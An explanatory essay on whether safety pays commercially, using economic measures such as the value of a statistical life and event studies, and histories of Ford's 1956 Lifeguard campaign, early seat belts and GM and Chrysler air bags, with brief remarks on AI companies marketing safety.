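# Whether safety sells: evidence from cars, aviation and cloud computing

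## What it means for safety to sell, and how it is measured

Economists and business historians study whether a firm earns more by offering a safer product, and whether it loses money when its product fails. Cars, aviation and cloud computing offer some of the best evidence. Car makers have tried to sell safety since the 1950s. Airlines and aircraft makers have faced the commercial effects of crashes since the Comet, the first jet airliner, in the 1950s. Cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage over the internet, have had to win customers' trust since about 2008. In cars and aviation, safety means fewer deaths and injuries, while for cloud providers it mostly means security: keeping intruders away from customers' data and keeping the service running.

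"Safety doesn't sell," Lee Iacocca declared in 1972 as president of the Ford Motor Company, expressing the usual view in Detroit. *'Safety Doesn't Sell'*, a Business History Conference paper on car marketing, takes its title from his remark. The usual evidence was Ford's 1956 advertising campaign for its new safety features. According to Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, car makers cited that year's Ford to show that speed sells and safety does not. The museum The Henry Ford also says, in *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, that many in the industry drew this lesson. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, treated the saying as a hypothesis, reexamined what happened at Ford, and found much to suggest that safety does sell.

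A single case is weak evidence of whether safety sells. The conference paper concerns Malcolm Bricklin, whose start-up in New Brunswick, Canada, set out in 1973 to build "the world's first safety car" and failed in 1975. The failure fits Iacocca's view, but a new car maker can also fail because its cars cost too much to build or because it has too few dealers. Customers who turned down a Bricklin may also have disliked something about the car other than its safety features.

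People who sell artificial intelligence (AI) to businesses now make the opposite claim. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn (2025) called safety "a persuasive selling point" for the business customers of Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told a Stanford audience that "it's actually really good for business to be safe" (McDowell, 2026). In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) thinks the company should talk about safety less, because the word reminds the public of danger.

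Some of this disagreement is probably about the word "sell", which covers several ways of making money.

### Four commercial returns

A car maker that fits stronger door latches may be able to charge more for each car, or it may keep the same price and win customers from other makers. Both can be worth the same amount. A firm that sells 10,000 cars at a profit of $1,000 each would gain $1 million either by raising the price by $100, if its costs stayed the same, or by selling 1,000 more cars at the old price. Someone who studied only prices would miss the gain from extra sales.

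Safety can also save a firm money by reducing the lawsuits, recalls and canceled orders that follow failures. These savings are hard to find in the firm's accounts because they are losses that did not happen. Business buyers want to avoid such losses too, and sellers appeal to this. In one sales sheet, Anthropic promises customers fewer public-relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines.

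Finally, safety can determine whether a buyer considers a seller at all. A bank may refuse to consider a cloud provider that cannot produce a third-party audit, an examination by an outside body whose report or certificate buyers can rely on. The audit can make a sale possible without raising the price.

Admission of this kind makes safety an entry requirement, which a seller must meet to be considered but which brings no further advantage. A selling point wins customers or a higher price because rivals have less of it. Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive whom Kahn interviewed, made nearly the same distinction about whether an AI model does what its user asked. Jensen thinks this should not set one supplier apart from another, though for now it does, and says that inside Anthropic it has always been "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement.

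A safety feature can start as a selling point and become a condition of sale. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that in 1991, when few cars had air bags, a driver's air bag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to the price of a used car, in 2010 dollars. The premium then shrank by $300 to $1,100 a year as air bags spread. From the 1997 model year, US law required air bags for the driver and front passenger in every new car, so fitting them no longer gave a carmaker an advantage over its rivals. Few buyers would then have had reason to mention air bags when explaining why they chose one car over another, even if they would have objected to a car without them.

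### Willingness to pay, and belief

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a stated reduction in risk. Take a $200 option that cuts the owner's risk of death by 1 in 20,000 over the life of the car. If 20,000 people buy it, they spend $4 million between them and can expect one fewer death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk

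$200 ÷ (1/20,000) = $4 million

The name misleads many people, because the $4 million figure scales up what people pay for small changes in small risks and is not a price anyone would accept for certain death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a higher figure, $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At $14.2 million, cutting the risk of death by 1 in 20,000 is worth $710.

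Suppose a buyer values a statistical life at $10 million. This buyer would pay up to $500 for the option ($10 million ÷ 20,000), which is more than its $200 price. But if the buyer believes that it cuts the risk by only 1 in 100,000, they will value it at $100 and turn it down. An economist who saw the refusal and knew the true risk reduction would conclude that the buyer values a statistical life at less than $4 million. That estimate would be too low by a factor of at least two and a half, because the buyer underestimated how much the option reduces the risk.

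Something like this seems to have happened with air bags. Rohlfs and colleagues put the value of a statistical life for the median car buyer between about $7 million and $13 million. At the 25th percentile, their estimates ran from minus $9.6 million to plus $2.9 million. A negative value implies that buyers would pay to be in more danger, which is hard to believe of so many people. The economists attribute the negative estimates to distrust of air bags. In 1996 and 1997 news spread that air bags could harm young children and shorter drivers, and some buyers may have come to think that they raised the risk of death.

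Drivers also misjudge their baseline risk. In a 1998–1999 national survey that Rohlfs and colleagues cite, 41% of American adults rated their own risk of dying in a car accident as below average, and 17% rated it as above average. Someone who does not expect to crash sees little value in crash protection, regardless of test results.

The difference between taste and belief matters to a seller because better evidence, such as a published crash test or an outside audit, can persuade a buyer who doubts that the product works but will do little for one who accepts the figures and does not care. Purchases alone rarely show which kind of buyer the seller is dealing with. O'Brien (2018), in *Age, autos, and the value of a statistical life*, calls this a difficulty common to every study that infers the value of safety from what people do.

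### Asking buyers

Stated preference is what people say in surveys they would buy or avoid. The crudest way to measure it is to ask whether they would pay a specific price. Rohlfs and colleagues report that the share of American consumers who said they would pay an extra $500 for an air bag rose from 29% to 44% between 1990 and 1992. This gives one point on the demand curve at each date, but doesn't show whether people had come to care more about surviving a crash or to believe that air bags work.

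A choice experiment collects more information from each respondent. Researchers show people sets of two or more products with randomly varied features and prices, and ask which they would choose. From many such choices, they estimate how much each feature and each extra dollar of price changes the odds that people choose a product. Dividing the effect of a feature by the effect of a dollar gives the amount people would pay for that feature. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) applied this method to subscriptions for AI assistants. Respondents would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. Privacy is related to safety but not the same thing, though the procedure would be the same for a lower risk of injury.

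Surveys can estimate what people would pay for products that do not exist yet, which sales records cannot, but they cannot show that anyone would actually pay. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions*, a review of the field, notes that stated-preference studies, which use surveys, produce smaller estimates of the value of reducing the risk of death than studies of actual choices do. If the surveys are biased, they seem to understate this value, although one might expect people to overstate it when the money is hypothetical. The review lists the reason for the difference among the things that researchers still need to understand better.

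### Watching what they pay

Revealed preference is what people's purchases show they value. The simplest way to measure it is to count purchases, such as an airline's bookings or a car model's sales, before and after a crash. These counts don't show what sales would have been without the crash. If a model's sales fall 10% after a crash in a year when the whole market falls 8%, most of the drop is due to the wider decline rather than to safety concerns.

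Prices allow something finer. A hedonic price study splits a product's price into the amounts that buyers pay for each of its features. The researcher collects the prices of many car models along with their weight, power, fuel economy and death rate, and fits an equation of this kind:

price = base + (a × weight) + (b × power) + (c × fuel economy) − (d × risk of death) + error

The number d measures how far the price falls as the risk rises, with the other listed features held equal. Many studies use the logarithm of price, so d becomes a percentage. If one extra death per 10,000 cars, over the cars' lifetime, goes with a 2% lower price, the difference on a $20,000 car is $400. Dividing $400 by 1/10,000 gives a value of a statistical life of $4 million, the same as in the example of the $200 option.

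*Revisiting EPA's VSL* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2023) attributes the first such estimate from cars to Atkinson and Halvorsen, who in 1990 used data on 112 models of new 1978 cars. Later researchers matched cars to the households that owned them. *Rates of Time Preference and Consumer Valuations of Automobile Safety* (Dreyfus and Viscusi, 1995) used data on almost 3,000 households and found a value of $2.6 million to $3.7 million. *The Price of Safety* (Boulding and Purohit, 1996) estimated the prices of antilock brakes and air bags and concluded that buyers pay for a lower probability of death, much as the arithmetic above implies. O'Brien modeled households' choices among cars and found values from $1.5 million to $19.2 million depending on the buyer's age, with the highest in middle age.

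Some of this wide spread comes from problems that Cropper and colleagues find in all work of this type. A model's death rate depends on who drives it as well as on how it was built. If reckless young men favor a certain coupe, the coupe will look dangerous, so Atkinson and Halvorsen added the age, drinking and seat-belt use of the drivers in fatal crashes to their equation. Cars with lower death rates also tend to have lower injury rates, so a study that leaves out injuries will overstate how much of the premium buyers pay for the lower risk of death. The risk of death is also correlated with weight, body type and fuel economy, which buyers value for other reasons. If researchers omit a feature that safer cars share, such as a quieter cabin, their equation will include what buyers pay for that feature in the price of safety.

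Rohlfs and colleagues got around much of this with a natural experiment. Each model that stayed in production through the 1990s had no air bags in its early years and standard air bags in its later ones. They compared used cars of the same model from just before and just after the switch, when little else had changed, and tracked the premium for air bags from year to year. While air bags were scarce, the buyers who wanted them most set the price. As more cars had them, the price had to fall to attract less eager buyers, so the falling premium showed how willingness to pay varied across the population.

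The formula provides a rough check on these figures. A driver's air bag cut deaths by about 20 per million vehicles a year. That reduction is worth $200 a year to someone who values a statistical life at $10 million, or $2,000 over ten years of driving, ignoring interest. This total matches the bottom of the estimated range for the 1991 premium.

A hedonic study measures what buyers paid for a feature but not what it cost to supply, so it cannot show whether the seller made money.

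### Watching the share price

Losses after an accident call for a different tool. An event study measures how far a firm's share price moved, beyond what the market explains, after a dated event such as a crash or a data breach. The part that the market does not explain is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Alpha is the share's usual daily drift when the market stands still, and beta is how strongly the share follows the market. Researchers estimate both from an ordinary stretch of trading before the event. Suppose that a share falls 4% on the day of an accident, while the market falls 1%. Alpha is 0 and beta is 1.2, so the share would have fallen 1.2% anyway:

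−4% − (0 + 1.2 × −1%) = −2.8%

For a firm worth $5 billion the day before, that is a loss of $140 million.

Whether the figure is convincing depends on how volatile the share is. If its unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a move of at least 2.8% in either direction happens by chance on about one day in sixteen, so a careful researcher would hesitate to attribute it to the accident. Adding up abnormal returns over several days captures the effect of news that comes out slowly, but it also captures the effect of more unrelated news.

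An event study cannot show whether customers left, because the change in share price combines investors' guesses, within a few days of the event, about lawsuits, fines, repairs and lost orders. The return to safety also depends on how much the spending lowers the chance of an accident, so it is less than the full $140 million. If extra spending would have lowered the chance of such an accident from 2% a year to 1%, it would have saved shareholders an expected $1.4 million a year. A firm that spent more than that would have needed one of the other returns to make up the difference.

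## Advertising safety: Ford's 1956 Lifeguard campaign

Ford's safety campaign lasted only a few months, in the fall and winter of 1955–56, but car makers cited it as proof that safety doesn't sell. Ford called the safety features of its 1956 cars "Lifeguard Design" and set aside a third of its advertising budget to promote them. By January it was losing ground to its main rival, Chevrolet, a division of General Motors (GM), and management told the publicity staff to go back to promoting styling and performance. The sales figures don't support the later claim that the campaign flopped, and they give little support to the opposite claim, that the public wanted safety and Ford abandoned a successful campaign.

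### Crash research at Cornell and Ford

The research behind the campaign began with aircraft. Hugh DeHaven, an aviation safety researcher at Cornell University, studied people who had survived falls from great heights. According to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2003), DeHaven found that the survivors had landed on something that bent or gave way, in a position that spread the force over much of the body. In the early 1950s, DeHaven's group applied the same reasoning to cars. For sixty days, highway patrolmen and doctors in parts of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina filled out detailed forms on every wreck.

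Ronan reports that in the Cornell results, first published in December 1954, ejection from a crashing car more than doubled the risk of significant injury and caused the injuries of about 20% of the victims. This contradicted many motorists' belief that a person thrown clear of a crash would usually survive. Cornell recommended stronger door latches and seat belts.

Ford started its own crash research in 1951 under Alex Haynes, a safety engineer from the aviation industry. In 1955 the company compared 81 cars with belts to 81 without, matching them by make, weight, type of accident and speed of impact. Belts reduced injuries by about 60%. Ronan calls this a valid test of belts alone. The sample was small, though, and the few motorists who had bought belts by then may have differed from others in ways Ford did not match.

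Haynes had the backing of Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division (the maker of Ford-brand cars) and later became US secretary of defense. Some older executives, including several who had come from GM, thought any mention of accidents would hurt sales. McNamara showed them the Cornell reports and argued that the government would step in if the industry did nothing. The government did so ten years later.

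Ford also had a commercial motive. GM had restyled the 1956 Chevrolet, while Ford had hardly changed its car and expected a very bad year. Safety would give the dealers something new to talk about. McNamara was probably sincere as well. Time's profile *Defense* describes him pestering Ford officials about safety.

### General Motors' objections

GM refused to help pay for Cornell's work. Ford and Chrysler gave the project $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half its budget. In 1955, Howard Gandelot, GM's safety engineer, chaired an industry trade association committee that studied seat belts. The committee concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving" and that engineers could not ethically recommend them until somebody knew whether they prevented injuries or caused them. Gandelot gave great weight to an Ohio State University study in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a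 cage with window-washers' belts and dropped the cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the association never released it.

According to a critic whom Ronan quotes, GM also felt that anything that made driving look less than fun was "hurting business." A safety advertisement can win customers from rivals and still reduce the industry's total sales if it makes people nervous about driving. GM had half the American market and would have borne about half of any such loss, so it had good reason to object even if the advertisements worked for Ford.

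### What Ford offered, and at what price

Three Lifeguard features were standard on every 1956 Ford: door latches that resisted springing open in a crash, a steering wheel with a deeply recessed hub that would give way slowly under the driver's chest, and a mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass. Buyers paid extra for seat belts and for padding on the instrument panel and sun visors. The padding cost $16, or $25 with the belts. That leaves $9 for the belts, the price The Henry Ford gives in *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. Ronan also gives a price of about $30 for two front belts, installed. The two prices agree if $9 bought one belt, since two belts would then cost $18 and dealers charged $12 to install a pair.

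Ford supplied the belts and padding at cost, so the campaign could pay for itself only by selling more cars. Making belts standard would have cost $37.5 million (five $5 belts in each of 1.5 million cars), well over Ford's entire advertising budget.

Ford presented the Lifeguard package in September 1955 at a two-day forum for 150 traffic and accident specialists. Guests watched engineers crash four new Ford Fairlanes with dummies inside. Henry Ford II, the company's president, handed Cornell a check for $200,000. Benson Ford offered the specifications to any car maker that wanted them, saying that Ford did not regard the devices as "competitive sales secrets". His offer suggests that the company was not trying to make safety a lasting selling point.

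### The advertisements and the retreat

Ford was less generous to competitors in its advertising. Showroom brochures placed pictures of crashed Fords and Chevrolets side by side. On live television, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt. John Moore, DeHaven's successor at Cornell, introduced the new models in a Ford-sponsored television special.

Even at the campaign's height, Ford's plan called for roughly equal parts of styling, safety and performance. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and reserved a third of it, about $7.3 million, for safety. That was more than the increase of about $5 million, so if Ford had spent almost nothing on safety before, its budget for all other themes combined fell from about $16.8 million to $14.5 million, just as Chevrolet was promoting a restyled car.

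A national survey a month after the launch found that almost 60% of car owners understood the safety package and connected it with Ford. A later summary by Ford's marketing research office put awareness at 55% and reported that a third of all car owners had come to think a Ford was safer to drive than a Chevrolet or a Plymouth (cited in Gringhuis, 1969, *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed*).

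Ford's competitive position stayed strong until late December 1955, when GM began to pull ahead. In late January 1956 Ford's top management ordered the public relations department to play down safety and promote performance and styling. The new advertisements appeared in March, and by late summer Ford's advertising did not mention safety. The safety equipment stayed on sale, and Ford kept the package for 1957 but added nothing to it.

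### Ford's sales against the industry and against Chevrolet

Ford's factory sales of passenger cars fell 25.5% in 1956, to 1,668,340, but the whole industry's fell 26.6%, so Ford did slightly better than average. If its sales had fallen at the industry's rate, it would have sold about 25,000 fewer cars. Even if safety advertising produced all of those extra sales, and Ford spent the full $7.3 million on it, the advertising would have cost about $290 per extra car.

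Some Ford Division officials claimed a far larger benefit, about 200,000 cars more than they had expected to sell. That number depends on a forecast by people who feared disastrous sales, and outsiders cannot check it.

The Ford Motor Company's share of new-car registrations, including Mercury and Lincoln, rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956. GM's stayed at 50.8%, and Chrysler's fell from 16.8% to 15.5%. Ronan relies on these company totals, which don't separate out Ford and Chevrolet, the two makes that competed most directly. Ronan's table of makes does, but its columns are hard to match to years. The figures for Ford, Mercury and Lincoln add up to the company's totals only if the last three columns cover 1955 to 1957. On that reading, the Ford make's share rose from 21.9% to 23.1% in 1956, while Chevrolet's rose from 22.8% to 26.3%.

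Calendar-year figures also fit the campaign badly because they leave out the fall of 1955, when Ford was advertising safety hardest, and include the fall of 1956, when its restyled 1957 cars were already in showrooms. Ford's research office used model years instead and found that the company's share had not changed. Chevrolet gained 2.8 points. Gringhuis gives the Ford make's loss as 0.02 points, which is probably an error for 0.2, because the same passage gives Cadillac's gain as 0.04, and GM's total is correct only if Cadillac gained 0.4.

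Ford built more cars than Chevrolet, according to one set of figures from *Sales Ad Saturday*, an article on a car enthusiasts' site.

| Change from 1955 to 1956 | Ford make | Chevrolet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of registrations, calendar year | up 1.2 points | up 3.5 points | Ronan |
| Market share, model year | down 0.2 points (probably) | up 2.8 points | Gringhuis |
| Cars built, model year | down 3% | down 8% | *Sales Ad Saturday* |

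Production is the weakest measure of demand, because factories can build cars that nobody has bought yet. Registrations are also flawed, because dealers sometimes registered unsold cars. The Detroit Bureau, a car-industry news site, has published a claim that Chevrolet's dealers did this at the end of 1955 to win that year's sales race. If so, some cars that customers bought in early 1956 were counted in 1955, and Chevrolet's real gain in 1956 was larger than registrations suggest.

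Robert Lacey's 1986 history of Ford, which Weingroff quotes, called the campaign "a disaster" and said that Chevrolet widened its sales advantage by nearly 300%. The registration figures probably also explain that percentage. Chevrolet's lead over Ford nearly tripled, from about 65,000 cars to about 190,000, and the percentage is so large because the two makes had been almost level the year before.

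### What buyers ordered

Sales of the optional equipment are better evidence of interest in safety, because they don't depend on how people felt about the rest of the car. In a press release of November 1956, Ford said that buyers had ordered padding on 45% of its 1956 cars and that no option in its history had caught on so fast. In their first years, tinted glass had reached 6%, power steering 4% and automatic transmission 25%. The comparison overstates the padding's relative appeal, because at $16 it cost far less than an automatic transmission.

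The press release also said that one buyer in seven, about 14%, had ordered seat belts. Ronan also cites 11.2%, from a Harvard dissertation by Paul Halpern, and Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline a New Flavor in an Old Wrapper* puts the share at 20%. The lowest figure amounts to about 164,000 cars. McNamara told a congressional subcommittee that demand had far exceeded expectations. He said buckle makers used to supplying 50 a month for aircraft had orders from Ford for 1,000 a day, and dealers ran short. The figures may differ partly because of this shortage, if one source counted orders and another counted cars that left the factory with belts.

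Other makers offered belts that year and sold fewer. Studebaker's rate was 4.7%, and most others were lower. Chevrolet also sold belts and a padded dashboard as options but, according to Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first*, did not promote them heavily. By Ronan's lower estimate for the industry, Ford accounted for more than half of the 1956 cars with belts, though it sold only about a quarter of all cars. The advertising probably persuaded some people to buy belts. It may also have drawn people who already wanted belts to Ford's showrooms, which would have been worth more to the company.

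Still, at least four in five Ford buyers turned the belts down. Ford believed that belts in every vehicle would cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 20,000. With about 61 million vehicles in the country, that is about one life saved for every 300 vehicles over ten years. A buyer who accepted this estimate and refused a $30 pair of belts would have been valuing a statistical life at less than about $9,000. Even adjusted for inflation, that is a tiny fraction of the values found in later studies of car buyers. Most of these buyers probably doubted the benefit or disliked the belts. Many people feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, although Cornell found fire in only 0.2% of accidents that caused injuries and submersion in 0.3%.

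Some distrust of seat belts was reasonable. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organization, tried 39 brands of belt and found that two-thirds failed minimum standards, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. A buyer could not tell a good belt from a bad one by looking. Many belts also stained clothes.

The reasons people gave interviewers are harder to use as evidence. At the Chicago Automobile Show, 31% of those who wanted to buy a Ford named safety as their main reason. In McNamara's data, 14% of people who had actually bought a 1956 Ford did. John Crawford, an advertising professor, told Gringhuis that he went to an automobile show in 1956 to see what interested the public. Visitors kicked tires and admired the styling, but he heard almost nothing about safety until he reached the lobby, where researchers in white coats were asking people what mattered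 most about the new cars. Crawford suspected that people answered "safety" because they thought they should.

### Other explanations for Ford's year

Ford's research office attributed Chevrolet's gain to styling. It reported that the public liked the look of the 1956 Chevrolet better than that of the 1956 Ford, after preferring Ford's styling for three years. In 1957 Ford regained the advantage in styling, took 25.5% of the market and outsold Chevrolet. The research office treated this as proof that styling had been the problem. But Ford had also stopped advertising safety by then, so the 1957 results are also consistent with the view that the safety theme put buyers off.

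Ford's engines were competitive in 1956, so the horsepower race is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. Ford's standard top engine went from 162 to 200 horsepower that year, while Chevrolet's had 170, or 205 with an optional power package. Chevrolet still had the reputation for power, having put money into racing, won a series of stock-car races and built its advertising around the wins.

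General Motors also advertised safety. Gringhuis found a Chevrolet advertisement promising horsepower that would "zoom you out ahead with extra seconds of safety", and Pontiac claimed both "The Greatest Go" and the greatest safety. GM also ran a series called "The Key to Greater Safety", with photographs of its testing equipment. Gringhuis concludes that Ford chose the wrong emphasis, while its rivals mentioned safety and then moved on to what buyers cared about most. This seems plausible, though it doesn't explain why Ford's share held steady with an outdated car. Gringhuis attributes that to customers' familiarity with Ford but doesn't measure it.

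Late in the season, Lee Iacocca, then a Ford sales manager, ran a price promotion called "$56 for '56" that raised sales. Ford had dropped the safety theme by then, so sales for the full model year combine the effects of two campaigns, which makes the figures even harder to interpret.

Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked the industry's safety record, gave a different reason for the retreat. He alleged that in December 1955 a GM executive, with the approval of GM's president, Harlow Curtice, telephoned Ford's vice-president of sales to object to the campaign. According to Nader, GM also appealed to senior Ford executives who had once worked for GM, including Ford's chairman, Ernest Breech. The timing fits and GM had a motive, but Ford's management was also watching Chevrolet pull ahead that winter, which would have been reason enough to change the advertising.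 If Nader was right, the retreat is weak evidence of what customers wanted, because Ford might have ended even a successful campaign.

### How the saying took hold

Ford never officially accepted that the campaign had failed. Its November 1956 press release had a section headed "Public Will Buy Safety". In March 1966, when Congress was about to regulate car design, Ford's research office called the campaign "a success by every means of measurement."

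Ford's executives, however, named falling sales as their reason for dropping the theme. Curbside Classic attributes the remark "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars" to Henry Ford II. Weingroff gives a shorter version, "Ford sold safety and Chevy sold cars", and notes that people retold it for years. Car makers paired the story with the failure of Nash, a smaller company, to interest buyers in seat belts in 1949. They could then answer calls for safer cars by saying that the public had rejected them.

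By the 1960s, people in the car industry commonly said that safety didn't sell. Daugherty reports in a History.com article that an engineer told Nader a square foot of chrome sold ten times as many cars as the best door latch. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the industry considered safety "a sales dud" before 1966. *Styling vs. Safety* (Eastman, 1984), a history, has a chapter titled "Safety Doesn't Sell". Ronan drew heavily on the book's earlier dissertation version.

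Lacey added a psychological explanation, that motorists took the safety features as a sign that Fords were more likely to crash. Ford's survey suggests otherwise, since a third of car owners came to think the Ford was the safest of the three leading low-priced makes. Chevrolet does not seem to have thought safety would hurt sales, since in 1957 it gave its dealers a film called *Safety Built In*, which *1957 Chevrolet*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, interprets as a reply to Lifeguard.

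The evidence in the campaign's favor also comes from biased sources. The figure of one buyer in seven and the report of rapid uptake of padding come from Ford's press office, and Ronan quotes them from Nader's book. The claim of 200,000 extra cars comes from Ford officials by way of Nader and Halpern. Ronan wrote for the federal agency that regulates car safety and plainly regretted Ford's decision, blaming the ten-year delay in adopting belts for 200,000 deaths. That total assumes that if Ford had not retreated, every car would have had belts and everyone would have worn them, but most Ford buyers had declined to pay for them. The registration and factory figures come from the trade press and deserve more trust than either side's anecdotes.

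### What one model year can show

The trade figures are good enough to rule out a collapse. Ford kept its market share with a car that looked much like the previous year's, which it would not have done if its safety advertising had seriously repelled buyers.

Ford's market share figures can't show whether the campaign added sales. The company's share rose by 0.8 points in 1956, the year of the campaign, but it had fallen by more than three points in 1955 and it rose by two in 1957, and running a safety campaign caused neither of those changes. When other causes can move the share that much, a one-point effect in either direction could easily go undetected.

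Ford also chose the theme partly because it expected to do badly, so a simple comparison with the year before makes the advertising look less effective than it was. Correcting for this requires knowing how many buyers the restyled Chevrolet would have taken from Ford without the campaign, which nobody measured. Ford's share was flat over the model year, so if Chevrolet would have taken none, the campaign achieved nothing. If Chevrolet would have taken two points of the market, the campaign and anything else that helped Ford together added two points to Ford's share, or about 120,000 cars. Ford could have narrowed this range by running the safety advertisements in some cities and its usual ones in others, but it started and stopped them nationwide.

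## Safety equipment sold as an option: seat belts and air bags

When a safety device is an option with its own price, buyers can judge it separately from the rest of the car. In 1949, seven years before Ford's campaign, Nash became the first American car maker to offer seat belts as a factory option. By an often repeated count, Nash fitted belts in 40,000 cars and only 1,000 of the owners used them. According to *The Greatest Show of Love*, a history of seat belt advertising from the University of Illinois Archives, customers thought the belts uncomfortable and unsafe, and many removed them. Other makers, particularly GM, decided that belts were a waste of money.

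Nash's figure of 1,000 is the number of people who wore a belt, and Ford's 1956 orders show how many paid for one. This difference became important once the government made belts compulsory.

### The 1966 law

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 let the US government set minimum safety standards for every new car. In 1967 the government issued Standard 208, which required car makers to install seat belts. Buyers could no longer refuse belts, so sales no longer showed how much people would pay for them.

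In the early 1980s, only about 15% of Americans said they wore seat belts. Regulators had already tried to force drivers to wear them. Cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the driver buckled up, but many owners disconnected it, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974.

Since 1969 regulators had also been pressing for passive restraints, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. The two main kinds were air bags and seat belts that automatically cross people's bodies as they get into the car.

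### General Motors' air bags, 1974–76

In 1970 GM told regulators that it would put air bags in all its cars by 1975. It later planned a million for the 1974 and 1975 model years, then cut that to 150,000 in 1973, blaming tooling problems and the government's slow rule-making. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a 1982 paper from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that car makers repeatedly offered passive restraints when a rule seemed near and scaled back when it seemed less likely.

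GM sold the air bag as an option on full-size Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles, for $225 in 1974 and $315 by 1976. According to the *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, GM could have made 300,000 over the three years. It sold 10,243, or about one for every 216 of the 2,208,354 cars on which the option was available. Even the lowest estimate of Ford's seat belt orders in 1956 was 24 times that rate, though the belts were much cheaper.

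GM said it charged less than the air bags cost to make. John DeLorean, a former GM executive, argued that the company's usual way of working out costs would have led to a price of about $100. Both may have been right, because much of the cost was in tooling, which GM had to spread over 10,000 air bags instead of 300,000.

People also disagreed about whether GM had tried to sell its air bags. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles 2004) describes a 1976 Wall Street Journal survey that found many dealers knew little about the air bag, rarely mentioned it and often talked interested customers out of it. Some buyers couldn't find a car that had one. GM told Congress that it had given dealers a ten-minute film and bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in the 20 largest markets. The company had no data on how many air-bag cars dealers kept in stock.

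Of the 475 owners of cars with air bags who volunteered comments in a 1977 survey, only five complained that a dealer had discouraged them. This is weak evidence that dealers rarely discouraged buyers, because the survey left out anyone a dealer had talked out of buying one. GM officials later acknowledged that the company's failure to promote the air bag contributed to the weak demand.

*A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (Booz, Allen and Hamilton, 1983) drew on program documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. NHTSA sponsored the study to support its own air-bag effort, so it had an interest in a finding that better marketing could solve the problem. The researchers found that GM had presented the air bag as a convenience that did away with the shoulder belt. Buyers were worried about other things, such as whether it would go off by accident,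 whether it would block their view and what it would cost to replace. Besides paying $315, they had to give up the tilting steering wheel, a popular option on these cars.

Another survey, which GM sponsored in 1976, asked owners of air-bag cars why they had bought them. The most common answer was that the car they wanted already had one. Only 22% said they had wanted the safest car. Among owners of GM cars without air bags, 30% said they would not take one even at no extra cost. Better dealers and a lower price might have won over some of the other 70%, but people who would refuse a free air bag must have thought it useless or dangerous.

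A fairer trial was planned in January 1977, when William Coleman, the transportation secretary, got GM to agree to build 300,000 cars with air bags and Ford to build 140,000, at an expected price of about $100 for the whole front seat. In June his successor, Brock Adams, ordered passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year, and the manufacturers abandoned the trial. The Reagan administration canceled Adams's order in 1981, before it took effect.

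### The 1984 rule and Chrysler's change of course

In July 1984 the government issued a new rule requiring passive restraints in 10% of each maker's 1987 cars, 25% of its 1988 cars, 40% of its 1989 cars and all of its 1990 cars. The government would drop the rule if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts. Car makers could choose between devices such as automatic belts and air bags. NHTSA estimated that automatic belts would add $40 to the price of a car and a driver's air bag $220. To encourage makers to choose air bags, the rule counted each car that had one as one and a half cars during the first three years.

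Ford offered a driver's air bag as an option on its inexpensive Tempo and Topaz for 1987. It charged up to $815 for the air bag alone, or about $300 as part of a package, and sold between 10,000 and 12,000 in the first year without advertising. Ford reportedly lost money even at $815. Engineers hired by NHTSA to take apart a Tempo and price its components estimated that the air bag would add $815 to the retail price if Ford made 25,000 a year, but $258 if it made 350,000.

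Lee Iacocca fought air-bag rules in the 1970s as president of Ford. In 1988 Chrysler, which he then ran, announced that all its new cars would have a driver's air bag by 1990. Iacocca then appeared in television ads with people who had survived crashes in Chryslers. One of them, Karen McGowan of Maryland, had hit a tree head-on and said the air bag saved her life. In another ad, a stuntman drove a Chrysler into a barrier at 21 miles per hour and climbed out unhurt.

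Chrysler also re-created the scene of a real accident for television. The accident, in Virginia on March 12, 1990, was the first recorded collision in which air bags protected both drivers. According to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, two Chrysler LeBarons collided on a blind hilltop at a combined speed of 70 miles per hour. Only one driver was wearing a seat belt, but both walked away with minor injuries.

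The passive-restraint rule was a large part of why Iacocca came to support air bags. Rohlfs and colleagues cite a report in which Chrysler gave regulation as its main reason for adopting them. The company had to pay for some kind of passive restraint anyway, so it chose the one it could advertise.

Chrysler's profits don't show whether its air bags paid off, because the country was in a recession and Ford and GM did badly too. Chrysler sold about 145,000 cars with air bags in 1989 and 654,000 in 1990. Its profit fell from $359 million to $68 million, and in 1991 it lost $795 million.

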